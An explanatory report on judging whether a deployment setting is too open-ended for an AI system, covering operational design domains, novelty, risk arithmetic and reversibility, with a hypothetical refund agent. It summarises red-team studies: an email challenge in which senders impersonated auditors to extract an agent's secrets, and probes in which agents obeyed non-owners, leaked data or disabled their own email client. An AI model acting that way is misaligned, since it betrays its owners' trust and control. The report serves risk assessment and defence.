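# Predicting Whether a Deployment Environment Is Too Open-Ended for an AI System

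## What makes an environment open, and what has to be predicted

People usually test an AI system in one setting and use it in another. For the tests, someone has usually chosen the inputs, fixed the rules and decided in advance what counts as a right answer. The working setting may be messier, with requests in forms that nobody listed, changes in software and suppliers, and some users who may want the system to fail. A system that did very well in tests can then do badly in use, and anyone about to deploy one would like to know beforehand whether it will. Engineers of self-driving vehicles have worked on parts of this problem, as have researchers in open-world learning, the study of systems that must cope with changes their designers did not foresee. More recently, the problem has also come up for developers of AI agents, which are systems built on language models that take actions such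 as sending email or paying out money.

### Closed and open settings

Chess is the usual example of a closed setting. The rules fix every legal move, and each game ends with a clear result. A strong program reaches positions that nobody has played before in almost every game, but the same few rules generate all of them, so good play in some positions is decent evidence of good play in the rest. In *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), an announcement from the US defence research agency DARPA, the programme manager Ted Senator asked what would happen if the rules changed in the middle of a game, for example if the board grew or rooks started to move like bishops. The program would have to detect the change, work out what it was and alter its play, and its record under the old rules is very little evidence of whether it could. Some of the vocabulary below comes from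 researchers in *SAIL-ON*, the DARPA programme that Senator was announcing, which has since ended.

A public email inbox is a very open-ended environment. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) described giving an agent an email address and a file of secrets, then posting the address on a technology forum as a challenge to get the secrets out. Within three days, 1,600 senders had written 4,000 emails. They posed as auditors, administrators and the agent's own future self, and several tried French, Spanish or Italian. Nobody extracted the secrets, but two problems arose that few test plans would have listed: Google suspended the account because the traffic set off its fraud detection, and after a few hundred attacks the agent began to skip emails because it assumed they were attacks too.

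Hostility on this scale is unusual, but ordinary customers can also make an environment too difficult for an agent. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending business in which other AI programs played the customers, and then helped Anthropic put an agent in charge of a real office shop. The agent did well in the simulation but struggled in the shop. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson blamed this partly on the real world's greater complexity, but mostly on the human customers and the strange situations they created.

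### The terms, and an invented example

Suppose, as a running example, that a retailer has an agent that decides refund requests. So far, customers have sent requests through a web form. The agent made 10 errors on 1,000 of these requests, all of them small. The retailer now wants the agent to answer 10,000 free-text emails a month.

The inbox is the *target environment*, the setting where the retailer means to deploy the system. The 1,000 form requests are the *validation*, the testing that supports the claim that the system works. *Openness* is the extent to which a given system can encounter situations in its target environment that its validation did not cover. Vehicle engineers specify an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to work. The refund agent's ODD has so far amounted to "requests that come through the form".

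A *novelty* is a feature of the environment that was absent from the system's training or validation, or that breaks an assumption the system relies on. An email might contain a photograph of a broken lamp, or complaints about three orders where the form allowed only one. The *novelty rate* is the share of cases in the target environment that are of a kind new to the system. Novelty differs from surprise. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) defines a surprising event as one that occurs despite being very improbable in its context. A refund request for a grand piano would surprise most retailers, but it is not a novelty for the agent if the validation already included such requests.

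*Distribution shift* is a difference between the statistics of the test data and those of the target environment. It can happen without any novelty. For example, if angry customers prefer email, the agent may see the same kinds of request as before but in quite different proportions. *Domain complexity* is the size, sparsity and diversity of the situations an environment can produce. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes complexity, which describes the whole space of possibilities, from difficulty, which is the challenge posed by a particular novelty. The *adaptation gap* is the fall in success rate when the task stays the same but an assumption about the environment no longer holds.

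*Adversarial presence* covers whether anyone in the environment tries to make the system fail, how often, and how persistently. *Stakes* are how severe and how reversible the consequences of a failure are. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

### Why no environment is too open in itself

Openness is defined relative to a given system, and the choice of system matters. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a simulator for testing agents on unexpected changes, treats novelty as relative to the agent. The height of a lamp is a new concept to a robot vacuum cleaner but irrelevant to its cleaning. If someone flips the layout of a room, a robot that navigates by a memorised layout will have difficulty, but one that measures distances with a laser scanner may not. Doctor and colleagues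 make the same point by comparing a rock in the path of a bulldozer with one in the path of a vacuum cleaner.

These are thought experiments, but *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) reports a real experiment on CartPole, a toy problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent simulated each possible push one step ahead, using fixed assumptions about the physics, and chose the better one. The researchers then changed the physics without updating the agent's assumptions. Within reasonable limits, a wrong value for gravity or the pole's length made the simulations inaccurate, but the agent's pushes still kept the pole up. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt performance, increasingly so as the force departed further from what the agent assumed, because such a force changes which push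 is right.

To keep the two effects apart, Boult and colleagues measure how different a changed world is separately from what the change costs. They call the cost *regret*:

regret = (loss from the agent's action) − (loss from the best possible action)

Even a large change does not matter if it has zero regret, so the number of differences between the test setting and the target environment is not enough by itself to predict failure.

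Language-model agents show the same dependence. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took computer tasks that an agent had already solved and broke an assumption behind each solution. For example, they might make the folder where the agent had written its results read-only. They kept only changes that defeated the original solution but left the task solvable, since an arbitrary change often makes no difference. On one set of 140 task pairs, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and 61.9% of the altered ones, while Kimi-2.6 solved 92.7% and 74.7%. The same alterations reduced GPT-5.4-mini's success rate far more, so Kimi-2.6 did better on the altered tasks despite doing slightly worse on the originals.

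This relativity has a limit. Singh and colleagues derived their changes from the strategies of a single model, GPT-5.5, yet all seven models in the study encountered the changed component in 91 to 99% of runs. Systems of similar design seem to share many assumptions, so an assessor can probably learn something about one agent's exposure from another agent's problems.

How the owner sets up an agent matters as well as which model it runs on. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat access and the ability to run commands on their own machines, and twenty researchers probed them for two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. One disabled its own email client to try to protect a secret. Irarrázaval's agent ran on the same open-source framework, with fifteen lines of instructions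 that forbade it to reveal credentials or run commands from emails, and it did not reveal its secret. The comparison is loose because the attackers and some of the underlying models differed, and the researchers could hold long conversations, while most of Irarrázaval's correspondents tried once. Still, it is a reason not to declare email in itself too open-ended for AI.

The task matters too. A city street is far more complex than a chessboard, but as Doctor and colleagues observe, a car that only has to move forward one metre has an easier job than a chess program facing a strong opponent. So the retailer has to specify the agent, the task and the inbox together in its question, along with a failure rate it could accept.

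### How often, how likely, how costly

The risk of an environment depends on how often unfamiliar or hostile cases arise, how likely the system is to fail on them, and how much harm a failure does. People often conflate these, but computer security has a tradition of separating them. The Art of Service's *Likelihood and Impact Determination* summarises the risk-assessment guide from NIST, the US standards institute, which has assessors estimate the likelihood that someone starts an attack, the likelihood that the attack does harm, and the size of the harm. Combining these estimates takes some care. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* criticises the guide's table for sometimes rating the overall likelihood of a loss above the likelihood of the attack, even though the loss can occur only if the attack does.

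With numbers the combination is simple. Sort the cases into kinds. Let *f* be the share of cases that belong to a kind, *p* the chance that the system fails on a case of that kind, and *c* the average cost of such a failure. Then, adding up over all the kinds:

failure rate = sum of *f* × *p*

expected cost per case = sum of *f* × *p* × *c*

The failure rate can therefore change considerably even when the system does not. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. In Germany, where there are roughly three dogs for every four cats, the figure is 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, but they assumed different values of *f*, and neither test set matched the target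 environment.

An improving record can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the office shop's agent became much better at good-faith business and gave away fewer unwise discounts. Better instructions helped, but the staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which lowered *f* without showing that *p* had fallen. The later figures would probably be too optimistic as a forecast for a new shop, where customers would still be curious.

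In Irarrázaval's inbox the pattern was the opposite. Hostile cases arrived constantly, but the failure the attackers were trying to cause never happened. Willison (2026) reports a final count of 6,000 attempts without a leak, but still recommends against deploying an agent where such an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed. This is advice about *c* and also a warning about *p*, which the challenge measured only for the attackers who took part.

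For the invented refund agent, the validation provides a usable estimate of *p* for form requests but none for the kinds of request that the form kept out. It also provides little information about *c*, because all ten errors were small and a large one may not have come up yet. The quantities are not independent here, because whoever requests a mistaken refund gets the money. If a trick works and pays well, more people are likely to try it.

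### What would count as predicting it

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the predictability of AI as the extent to which people can anticipate certain measurable outcomes, such as performance and safety. It argues that predicting these outcomes is usually a more sensible goal than predicting every step of a system's behaviour. An assessor needs to predict the agent's failure rate in the target environment or, if that isn't possible, how environments rank by difficulty, such as which of two inboxes will give the agent more trouble. The assessor has to write down the prediction before anyone looks at the results.

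*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the closest thing to an ideal example. The team took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply, and measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They froze these rates as forecasts, then measured the same misbehaviours in real traffic. The forecasts included a correction to the method made after the release, but before the team had looked at the outcomes. The team judges such a forecast by whether the list of misbehaviours missed an important one, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

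Over this and earlier releases, the forecasts got the direction right in 84% of the cases where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had barely changed. Where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation did better than that assumption in 8 of 11 categories. A fair test of a forecasting method has to include some rates that changed, because those are the cases where a forecast is useful.

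OpenAI also had the advantage of a large stock of real conversations from the environment where it was deploying its new model. The retailer already knows its agent but has no such data, because it has not yet sampled the environment it is moving the agent into.

Ranking requires less precision than predicting exact scores. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a customer-service agent at the bank Nubank, using 250 simulated conversations and 1,000 real ones for each version, and found a high correlation between the simulated and real scores. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Four versions have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24, and Nubank already had the real conversations when it made the comparison. The paper also covered only one environment, while the retailer would want to rank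 several for the same agent.

Live trials in which people look for failures can show that a system has vulnerabilities. Shapira and colleagues note that a single concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate one, and their eleven case studies demonstrate several. The case studies don't include a count of ordinary interactions that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

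The simplest forecast for the hypothetical refund agent is that its 1% error rate on the form will carry over to email, resulting in 100 errors a month, all of them small. If the retailer has reason to expect a different figure, it should write that figure down, along with the rule for what counts as an error, before the agent receives its first email.

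## Describing the tested conditions and comparing them with the real ones

A forecast for the inbox has to start from the conditions that the 1,000 form requests tested. The retailer therefore needs separate written descriptions of those conditions and the ones in the inbox, in terms similar enough to compare. Engineers of self-driving vehicles have standards for this, which are a reasonable model.

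### How engineers write an ODD

The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. ASAM, an association that develops data formats for the car industry, quotes the 2021 version. That version adds to the short definition given earlier that an ODD can restrict the weather, place and time of day, and can require certain kinds of road or traffic to be present or absent. In one of ASAM's examples, the ODD of a motorway system might be four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions.

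That definition leaves open which conditions to write down. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), the standard numbered 34503, provides a common list of attributes in three groups:

- *Scenery* covers whatever stays in place, such as the type of road, its lanes, surface and signs, junctions, and temporary structures. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery too.
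- *Environmental conditions* are weather, particles in the air, lighting and connectivity.
- *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

An ODD is then a set of statements about these attributes. In the ISO format, these can be inclusions, exclusions or conditional statements. For a motorway system, an engineer might include divided motorways, exclude snowfall, and include rain only if the car stays below 50 mph. Engineers need conditional statements because two conditions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together.

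The list also needs a rule for conditions it leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes the two options in ASAM's OpenODD format. In restrictive mode, anything the engineer has not specified is outside the ODD, and in permissive mode it is inside. The engineer can choose one mode for the whole ODD or set it for each attribute. Restrictive mode seems the better default for an open environment, because a forgotten condition then counts as untested. But it only helps if a person or the system notices that the condition has arisen. For example, an agent that cannot tell forged receipts from real ones will process both, even if its ODD excludes forged receipts.

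According to ASAM, no list of attributes for an ODD can be complete, because nobody can specify every aspect of an open world beforehand. Engineers can only make the ODD complete relative to its list, by marking every entry as inside or outside.

### Comparing it with the target environment

ISO calls the target environment the *target operational domain*. This describes a place, where several different systems may have to operate, while the operational design domain (ODD) is a specification of one system. According to the standard, no ODD will in practice cover everything that can occur in the place, so it calls for an objective boundary between the two and for fallback manoeuvres that the vehicle carries out when it is outside its ODD. It also recommends testing scenarios on both sides of the boundary.

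Here is how part of the comparison might look for the invented refund agent:

| Attribute | Form requests (validation) | Emails (target environment) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order value | $5 to $500 | $5 to $500, with more large orders | Covered, but proportions differ |
| Orders per request | One | One or several | Partly covered |
| Reason for refund | Four menu options | The same four, and others in the customer's own words | Partly covered |
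| Attachments | None | Photographs, receipts | Not covered |
| Language | English | Mostly English | Partly covered |
| Sender | Logged-in customer | Anyone with the address | Not covered |

The last row is the easiest to forget because it describes who can reach the agent rather than what a request contains. The form's login page kept strangers out, so the retailer never had to consider "sender" a condition of the test.

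The entries have to be objective for the comparison to work. "Contains a photograph" is a usable entry, but "confusing email" is not, because two people sorting the same emails would disagree about which ones are confusing.

An ODD also doesn't describe behaviour. ISO and ASAM both distinguish it from a *scenario*, which adds what the participants do. Two emails might have identical entries in every row of the table, even though one customer accepts a refusal and the other replies five times, each time with a slightly different story. The retailer would need scenarios to test how the system handles the second customer.

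### Counting the combinations

Checking one attribute at a time is manageable, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Suppose the retailer's list has ten attributes with four values each. The number of complete combinations is

4^10 = 1,048,576

Even if 1,000 form requests had all been different, they would have covered less than 0.1% of these combinations. This figure somewhat overstates the problem because many of the combinations will never occur, but the retailer could still test only a small fraction of the rest.

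A common compromise is *pairwise coverage*, in which every value of each attribute appears in at least one test together with every value of each other attribute. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes out of ten, and 16 ways to choose a value for both, so the number of pairs is

45 × 16 = 720

Each test covers 45 pairs of attribute values at once, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 720 pairs. The minimum is 16, because any two attributes have 16 combinations of values and each test covers only one of them.

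Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined. The agent might handle French emails, gift-card payments and partial refunds correctly in every pairing, and still fail on a French email that asks for a partial refund to a gift card. Ten attributes with four values each have 120 × 64 = 7,680 three-value combinations. Each test covers 120 of them, so thirty tests cover at most 3,600, and more than half would remain untested.

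One success per pair is also weak evidence that the agent handles those pairs reliably. A conventional program that passes a test will normally pass it again, but a language-model agent may get a case right nineteen times and wrong the twentieth.

The results also don't translate into a failure rate. Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial testing of AI systems because it gives rare and common values roughly equal numbers of tests, so the share of tests passed has no particular relation to the share of real cases the system will get right. No scheme for combining listed values can produce a value missing from the list.

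### Describing the context of other systems

Lanes and rainfall are irrelevant to an inbox, so the retailer can borrow ISO's method but has to find its own attributes. Several authors have tried to extend the idea beyond cars.

Osborne and Hawkins argue in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that the context must describe the system's surroundings and also the tasks it can perform by itself and how it performs them. Their example is an airport shuttle whose front laser sensor fails. To judge the danger, an analyst must know what the shuttle was going to do, which people and vehicles it would meet, and whether it would have to go through a junction or a pedestrian crossing.

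Their method also limits the growth of such lists. The first draft has only broad headings, such as moving objects and fixed objects. After each round of design decisions, the team analyses the three parts together for hazards and adds detail only where the analysis shows a need for it. For example, "moisture" can remain a single word until the team has chosen the cameras and tyres, which determine whether to worry about wet lenses, wet floors or both. The team also works out which changes in the system or its surroundings should put the system into a reduced mode of operation with tighter restrictions.

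This approach seems sensible, and it would suit the retailer, which doesn't need a catalogue of every possible email. It does rely on the analysts to recognise a hazard before they have described it in detail. Osborne and Hawkins offer the approach for review and illustrate it with a package-carrying robot they were developing, but they don't test whether it finds hazards that an ordinary ODD would miss.

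Felske and colleagues adapt ODDs to farm machines, which usually drive in order to do another job, such as threshing or seeding. They add a layer for the work process to an existing six-layer model of road scenes. They then derive scenarios from the layers and repeatedly check the ODD against them to find gaps and contradictions. The demonstrations use constructed examples, so they show that the procedure can be carried out, but not how many gaps it would find on a real farm.

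For AI systems in general, the main proposal is from Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model as such, because it has too many possible uses. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no certificate for generic vehicles, and Khlaaf thinks AI should follow them, with a separate assessment for each intended use. The proposed ODD has five categories:

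- the application, such as finance or health;
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system uses and any human supervisors;
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as its training data or its interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language;
- assets, such as data and money.

The assessor has to consider every category, including any that do not look risky, and then search for hazards within the resulting description. This would help with the refund agent by prompting the assessor to ask who supervises it and to consider language as a matter of fair treatment as well as accuracy. But most of the categories are headings without measurable values. The taxonomy lists "input data", for example, but the retailer would have to add a limit such as "up to three orders per email" itself. Khlaaf's position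 paper supports the taxonomy with argument and the record of ODDs in the vehicle industry, but does not report a trial on deployed AI systems.

### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts who write an ODD by hand may overlook a condition, or a dependence between two of them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start instead from records of the conditions in which a system has operated. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per measured quantity, such as altitude or speed. The method puts a bump around every point, with a height of 1 at the point itself that falls towards 0 with distance. If α₁(x) to α_N(x) are the heights of the N bumps at some new condition x, the overall affinity of x is

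α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

One nearby record is enough to bring a condition's affinity close to 1. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity exceeds a threshold. The team uses held-out records to set this threshold so that the ODD wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions. If engineers already know that some conditions belong outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until the affinity there is low enough to exclude them.

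The real-world test used two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, because their intended operating limits were already known. The team built an ODD for each from several hundred thousand records and checked it on a million test points. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD were within the known limits. However, the method included only 59% of the points within the limits for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, even though the team had set the threshold to exclude 10% of valid conditions. The 10% target applies to conditions that resemble the records, and the records contained no points from large parts of the permitted range.

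The method is cautious about gaps in the data, but it does not detect danger. Christensen and colleagues note that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, so an unsafe condition that appears in the records stays inside the ODD. They also did not test the method under distribution shift, which is the retailer's situation. Somebody also has to choose what to measure. If the retailer recorded only order value and order age, almost every email would fall inside an ODD derived from the form.

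Wiesbrock's probabilistic ODDs address another weakness of ordinary ODDs, which list conditions without their frequencies. The modeller divides each attribute into classes, such as strong, moderate, weak and calm wind, and estimates how often each class occurs. If one attribute depends on another, as temperature does on season, the modeller describes the relationship with a simple function. An algorithm then computes a probability for every combination, so the modeller doesn't have to fill in enormous tables by hand. Testers can draw cases at random according to these probabilities and use the pass rate to estimate performance in use.

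Ideally, the modeller keeps splitting the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources, but reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection. The 2026 report works through a model of automatic train operation to demonstrate the modelling, but does not test it against failures in service.

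The same probabilities allow testers to reuse old results. Suppose 900 of the refund agent's form requests were returns, with 5 errors, and 100 were claims for damaged goods, also with 5 errors. If a sample of emails contained 60% returns and 40% damage claims, the reweighted error rate would be

0.6 × 5/900 + 0.4 × 5/100 = 2.3%

That is more than twice the 1% the retailer measured. The estimate is rough because there were so few errors of each kind, but it is a better starting point than 1%. Reweighting requires some tests of every kind of case that occurs in the target environment. The form produced no requests about three orders at once, so the retailer has no result for those requests to reweight.

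Representative testing also has drawbacks. If a type of request makes up one in 100,000 emails, 1,000 representative tests will probably not include any, even if a mistake on one would be serious. An average can also hide poor performance for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train that fails to detect light-skinned people on the track once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the requirement in the example. This can be fixed by applying the requirement to each group separately, with enough tests for each.

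### Conditions that nobody listed

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept driving. Waymo recalled the driving system on all 3,791 affected vehicles.

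ISO's taxonomy has entries for rainfall and for the road surface, and a 40 mph limit is ordinary. But Waymo had not excluded the conditions in which its cars were likely to encounter a flooded road with that limit. On the same day, it narrowed the ODD while it worked on a permanent fix. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads.

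AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that cars were caught in a storm soon after the new restrictions were in place. Waymo told the newspaper that the flooding had started before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one of its inputs. It did not answer a question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. An exclusion protects a system only to the extent that someone can tell in time that it applies, and Waymo had to exclude flooded roads using signs that a flood was likely.

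An earlier case involved a condition that few lists of road attributes would include. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before they proceed. This precaution, adopted early on, had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and so many requests arrived together that some cars waited for a response and added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area.

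In this case the list included dark traffic signals, and Waymo's cars had a rule for them. It omitted how many cars would need help at the same time. That number is not a feature of any one car's surroundings, so testing one car at a single junction would not reveal it. The refund agent could fail in the same way. If it refers doubtful requests to a member of staff, a faulty batch of lamps might produce 800 referrals in one day, even though the agent had handled each kind of request correctly in validation.

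### Whether a mismatch predicts failure

These cases suggest that failure is only loosely connected to being outside the tested conditions. Systems can fail even in familiar conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Construction zones are a foreseeable feature of freeways, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had to block the cars from the state's freeways after incidents of this kind.

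Systems can also do fine outside the tested conditions. In the CartPole experiment, moderate errors about gravity did not reduce the agent's performance. In the aircraft test, around half of the conditions within the intended limits fell outside the ODD that the method derived from data. Those conditions are undocumented, but this is not evidence that the aircraft systems would fail in them.

A direct test would score many deployments for mismatch in advance and then check whether those with high scores failed more often. Neither Christensen and colleagues nor Wiesbrock attempted this. Until someone does, it seems best to read a mismatch as marking where the evidence runs out. That is still worth something, because it limits what the retailer can claim. Let *u* be the share of emails of a kind that validation did not cover, *q* the error rate on the kinds it did cover, and *r* the error rate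 on the rest. The sum for the failure rate then has just two terms:

error rate = (1 − *u*) × *q* + *u* × *r*

Suppose *q* is the reweighted 2.3% and *u* is 10%, although estimating *u* is a problem in its own right. Because *r* is unknown, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2.1%, if the agent makes no errors on the unfamiliar emails, to 12.1%, if it gets all of them wrong. Both extremes are unlikely, but testing even another 10,000 form requests would not narrow the range.

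The retailer can do a little better by asking whether each mismatch changes what the agent should do. This applies the idea of regret from the CartPole work, using judgement instead of measurement. An email in French about a broken lamp calls for the same decision as one in English, so if the agent reads French well, the mismatch probably matters little. But when an email comes from someone who has not logged in, the correct response may be to refuse a refund that the agent would rightly have paid through the form. An agent that still assumes every sender is the customer will get this wrong, so the retailer should test that row of the table first.

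## How the stakes set the tolerable failure rate and the testing required

Comparing the form with the inbox helps the retailer decide where to test first, but how much testing is enough depends on the stakes. The higher the stakes, the fewer failures the retailer can accept, and showing that a failure is very rare takes much more evidence than showing that it is fairly rare. The stakes usually don't affect whether a system fails, since an agent that misreads an email makes the same mistake whether it costs $20 or $5,000. The exception is that valuable targets attract attackers, who try to make the system fail.

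### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers have a standard way of rating stakes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the standard numbered 26262, deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. Engineers combine each malfunction with a driving situation, such as headlights that go out on a winding country road at night, an example from the consultancy Kugler Maag. They then rate the combination on three scales:

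- *Severity* is how serious the injuries could be, in four classes from S0 to S3.
- *Exposure* is how often the driving situation arises.
- *Controllability* is whether someone can manage the situation and avert the injury.

The ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D demands the most risk reduction. Anything below A needs only ordinary quality management, as arc42's *ISO 26262* explains. According to *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, by the parts supplier Aptiv, a speedometer that isn't working when the driver sets off could fall below A, because the driver will notice and can drive carefully, while brakes that fail at high speed could be rated D.

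Exposure measures how often the situation occurs, not how often the system malfunctions, so it depends on the target environment. If a fleet moves from lit city streets to country roads, its exposure goes up even though its headlights are no more likely to fail. For the invented refund agent, exposure would be the share of emails in which the agent could pay out a large sum. Severity would be the size of the loss, and controllability would be whether anyone could stop the payment in time.

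The standard is an imperfect fit for AI. NHTSA's study of lane-centring systems applied it but excluded perception failures that weren't caused by an electronic fault, such as those due to poor lighting. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these failures. Controllability is also harder to rate when nobody can take over, and NHTSA notes that some automated vehicles have no human operator.

For software, an ASIL determines which engineering practices a team must follow but does not specify what failure rate those practices will achieve. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, criticise IEC 61508, the more general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, on this point. They found it astonishing that its users still did not agree on what they could claim about a system's reliability after following the recommended practices. The retailer therefore needs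 its own failure-rate figure.

### Whether the damage can be undone

None of the three scales directly measures reversibility, which matters a great deal for an agent that moves money. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

- read-only actions, such as querying a database, which leave nothing to undo;
- reversible actions, such as creating a file, which the agent can undo exactly;
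- compensable actions, such as sending an email, which the agent can only make up for, for example with a correction;
- irreversible actions, such as a settled payment, for which no affordable remedy exists.

They define a task's *reversibility ratio* as

reversibility ratio = (read-only tools + reversible tools) / all tools

Before an agent runs, an assessor can calculate the share of its tools that are read-only or reversible. Suppose a refund agent has six tools, which let it look up an order, look up a customer, read the refund policy, flag an order, send an email and pay a refund. The first three are read-only and a flag is reversible, so the share is 4/6, or 67%.

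The ratio is quick to compute, but it is based on the number of tools, not the sums at risk. If the retailer added three more look-up tools, the ratio would rise to 7/9, or 78%, although the agent could lose as much money as before. Zhai and colleagues also derive a minimum number of costly actions from the ratio. That minimum is valid only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, and a refund agent might pay a refund in half its cases and hardly ever flag an order.

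Their experiments tested how well agents cope when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task, not whether the ratio predicts the damage from an agent's own mistakes. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, an agent that undid its work only back to the first conflicting action did about as well as one that started over, and discarded far fewer completed steps.

The classification seems more useful than the ratio because it shows which tools need changing. Zhai and colleagues suggest postponing irreversible steps. If the retailer held every refund for 24 hours before paying, it could still cancel a wrong one, provided somebody noticed the mistake in that time.

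### From an acceptable loss to a failure rate

To get a number, the retailer can start from what it is willing to lose. Suppose it calls a wrongful payout large if it exceeds $100. The payment tool lets the agent enter any amount, and the retailer assumes that a large wrongful payout would cost $5,000 on average. It is willing to lose five cents per message in this way. Then

tolerable failure rate = acceptable loss per message / cost per failure = $0.05 / $5,000 = 1 in 100,000

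At 10,000 emails a month, that is one large wrongful payout every ten months. This calculation uses averages, so it suits losses the retailer could absorb repeatedly. If a single failure could bankrupt the company or injure someone, the limit should be stricter than the calculated one.

The 1,000 form requests produced ten small errors and no large wrongful payouts. How much does that clean record prove?

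### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of a large wrongful payout on any one message. If the messages are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without one is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. A common convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

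(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*n*.

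With 1,000 clean messages, the bound is 3 in 1,000. At 10,000 emails a month, there could still be up to about 30 large wrongful payouts a month, or $150,000 at the assumed cost per payout. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the retailer would need about 300,000 clean messages, or 30 months of email.

The number of messages required depends on the chosen confidence, from only 69,000 at 50% to about 460,000 at 99%. These figures assume that no large wrongful payout occurs during testing. If one did, the retailer would need about 474,000 messages in total to support the same claim at 95%. Even an agent with a true rate of one in a million, ten times lower than the target, would have a 26% chance of making at least one such payout in 300,000 messages.

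### Cars and aircraft

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

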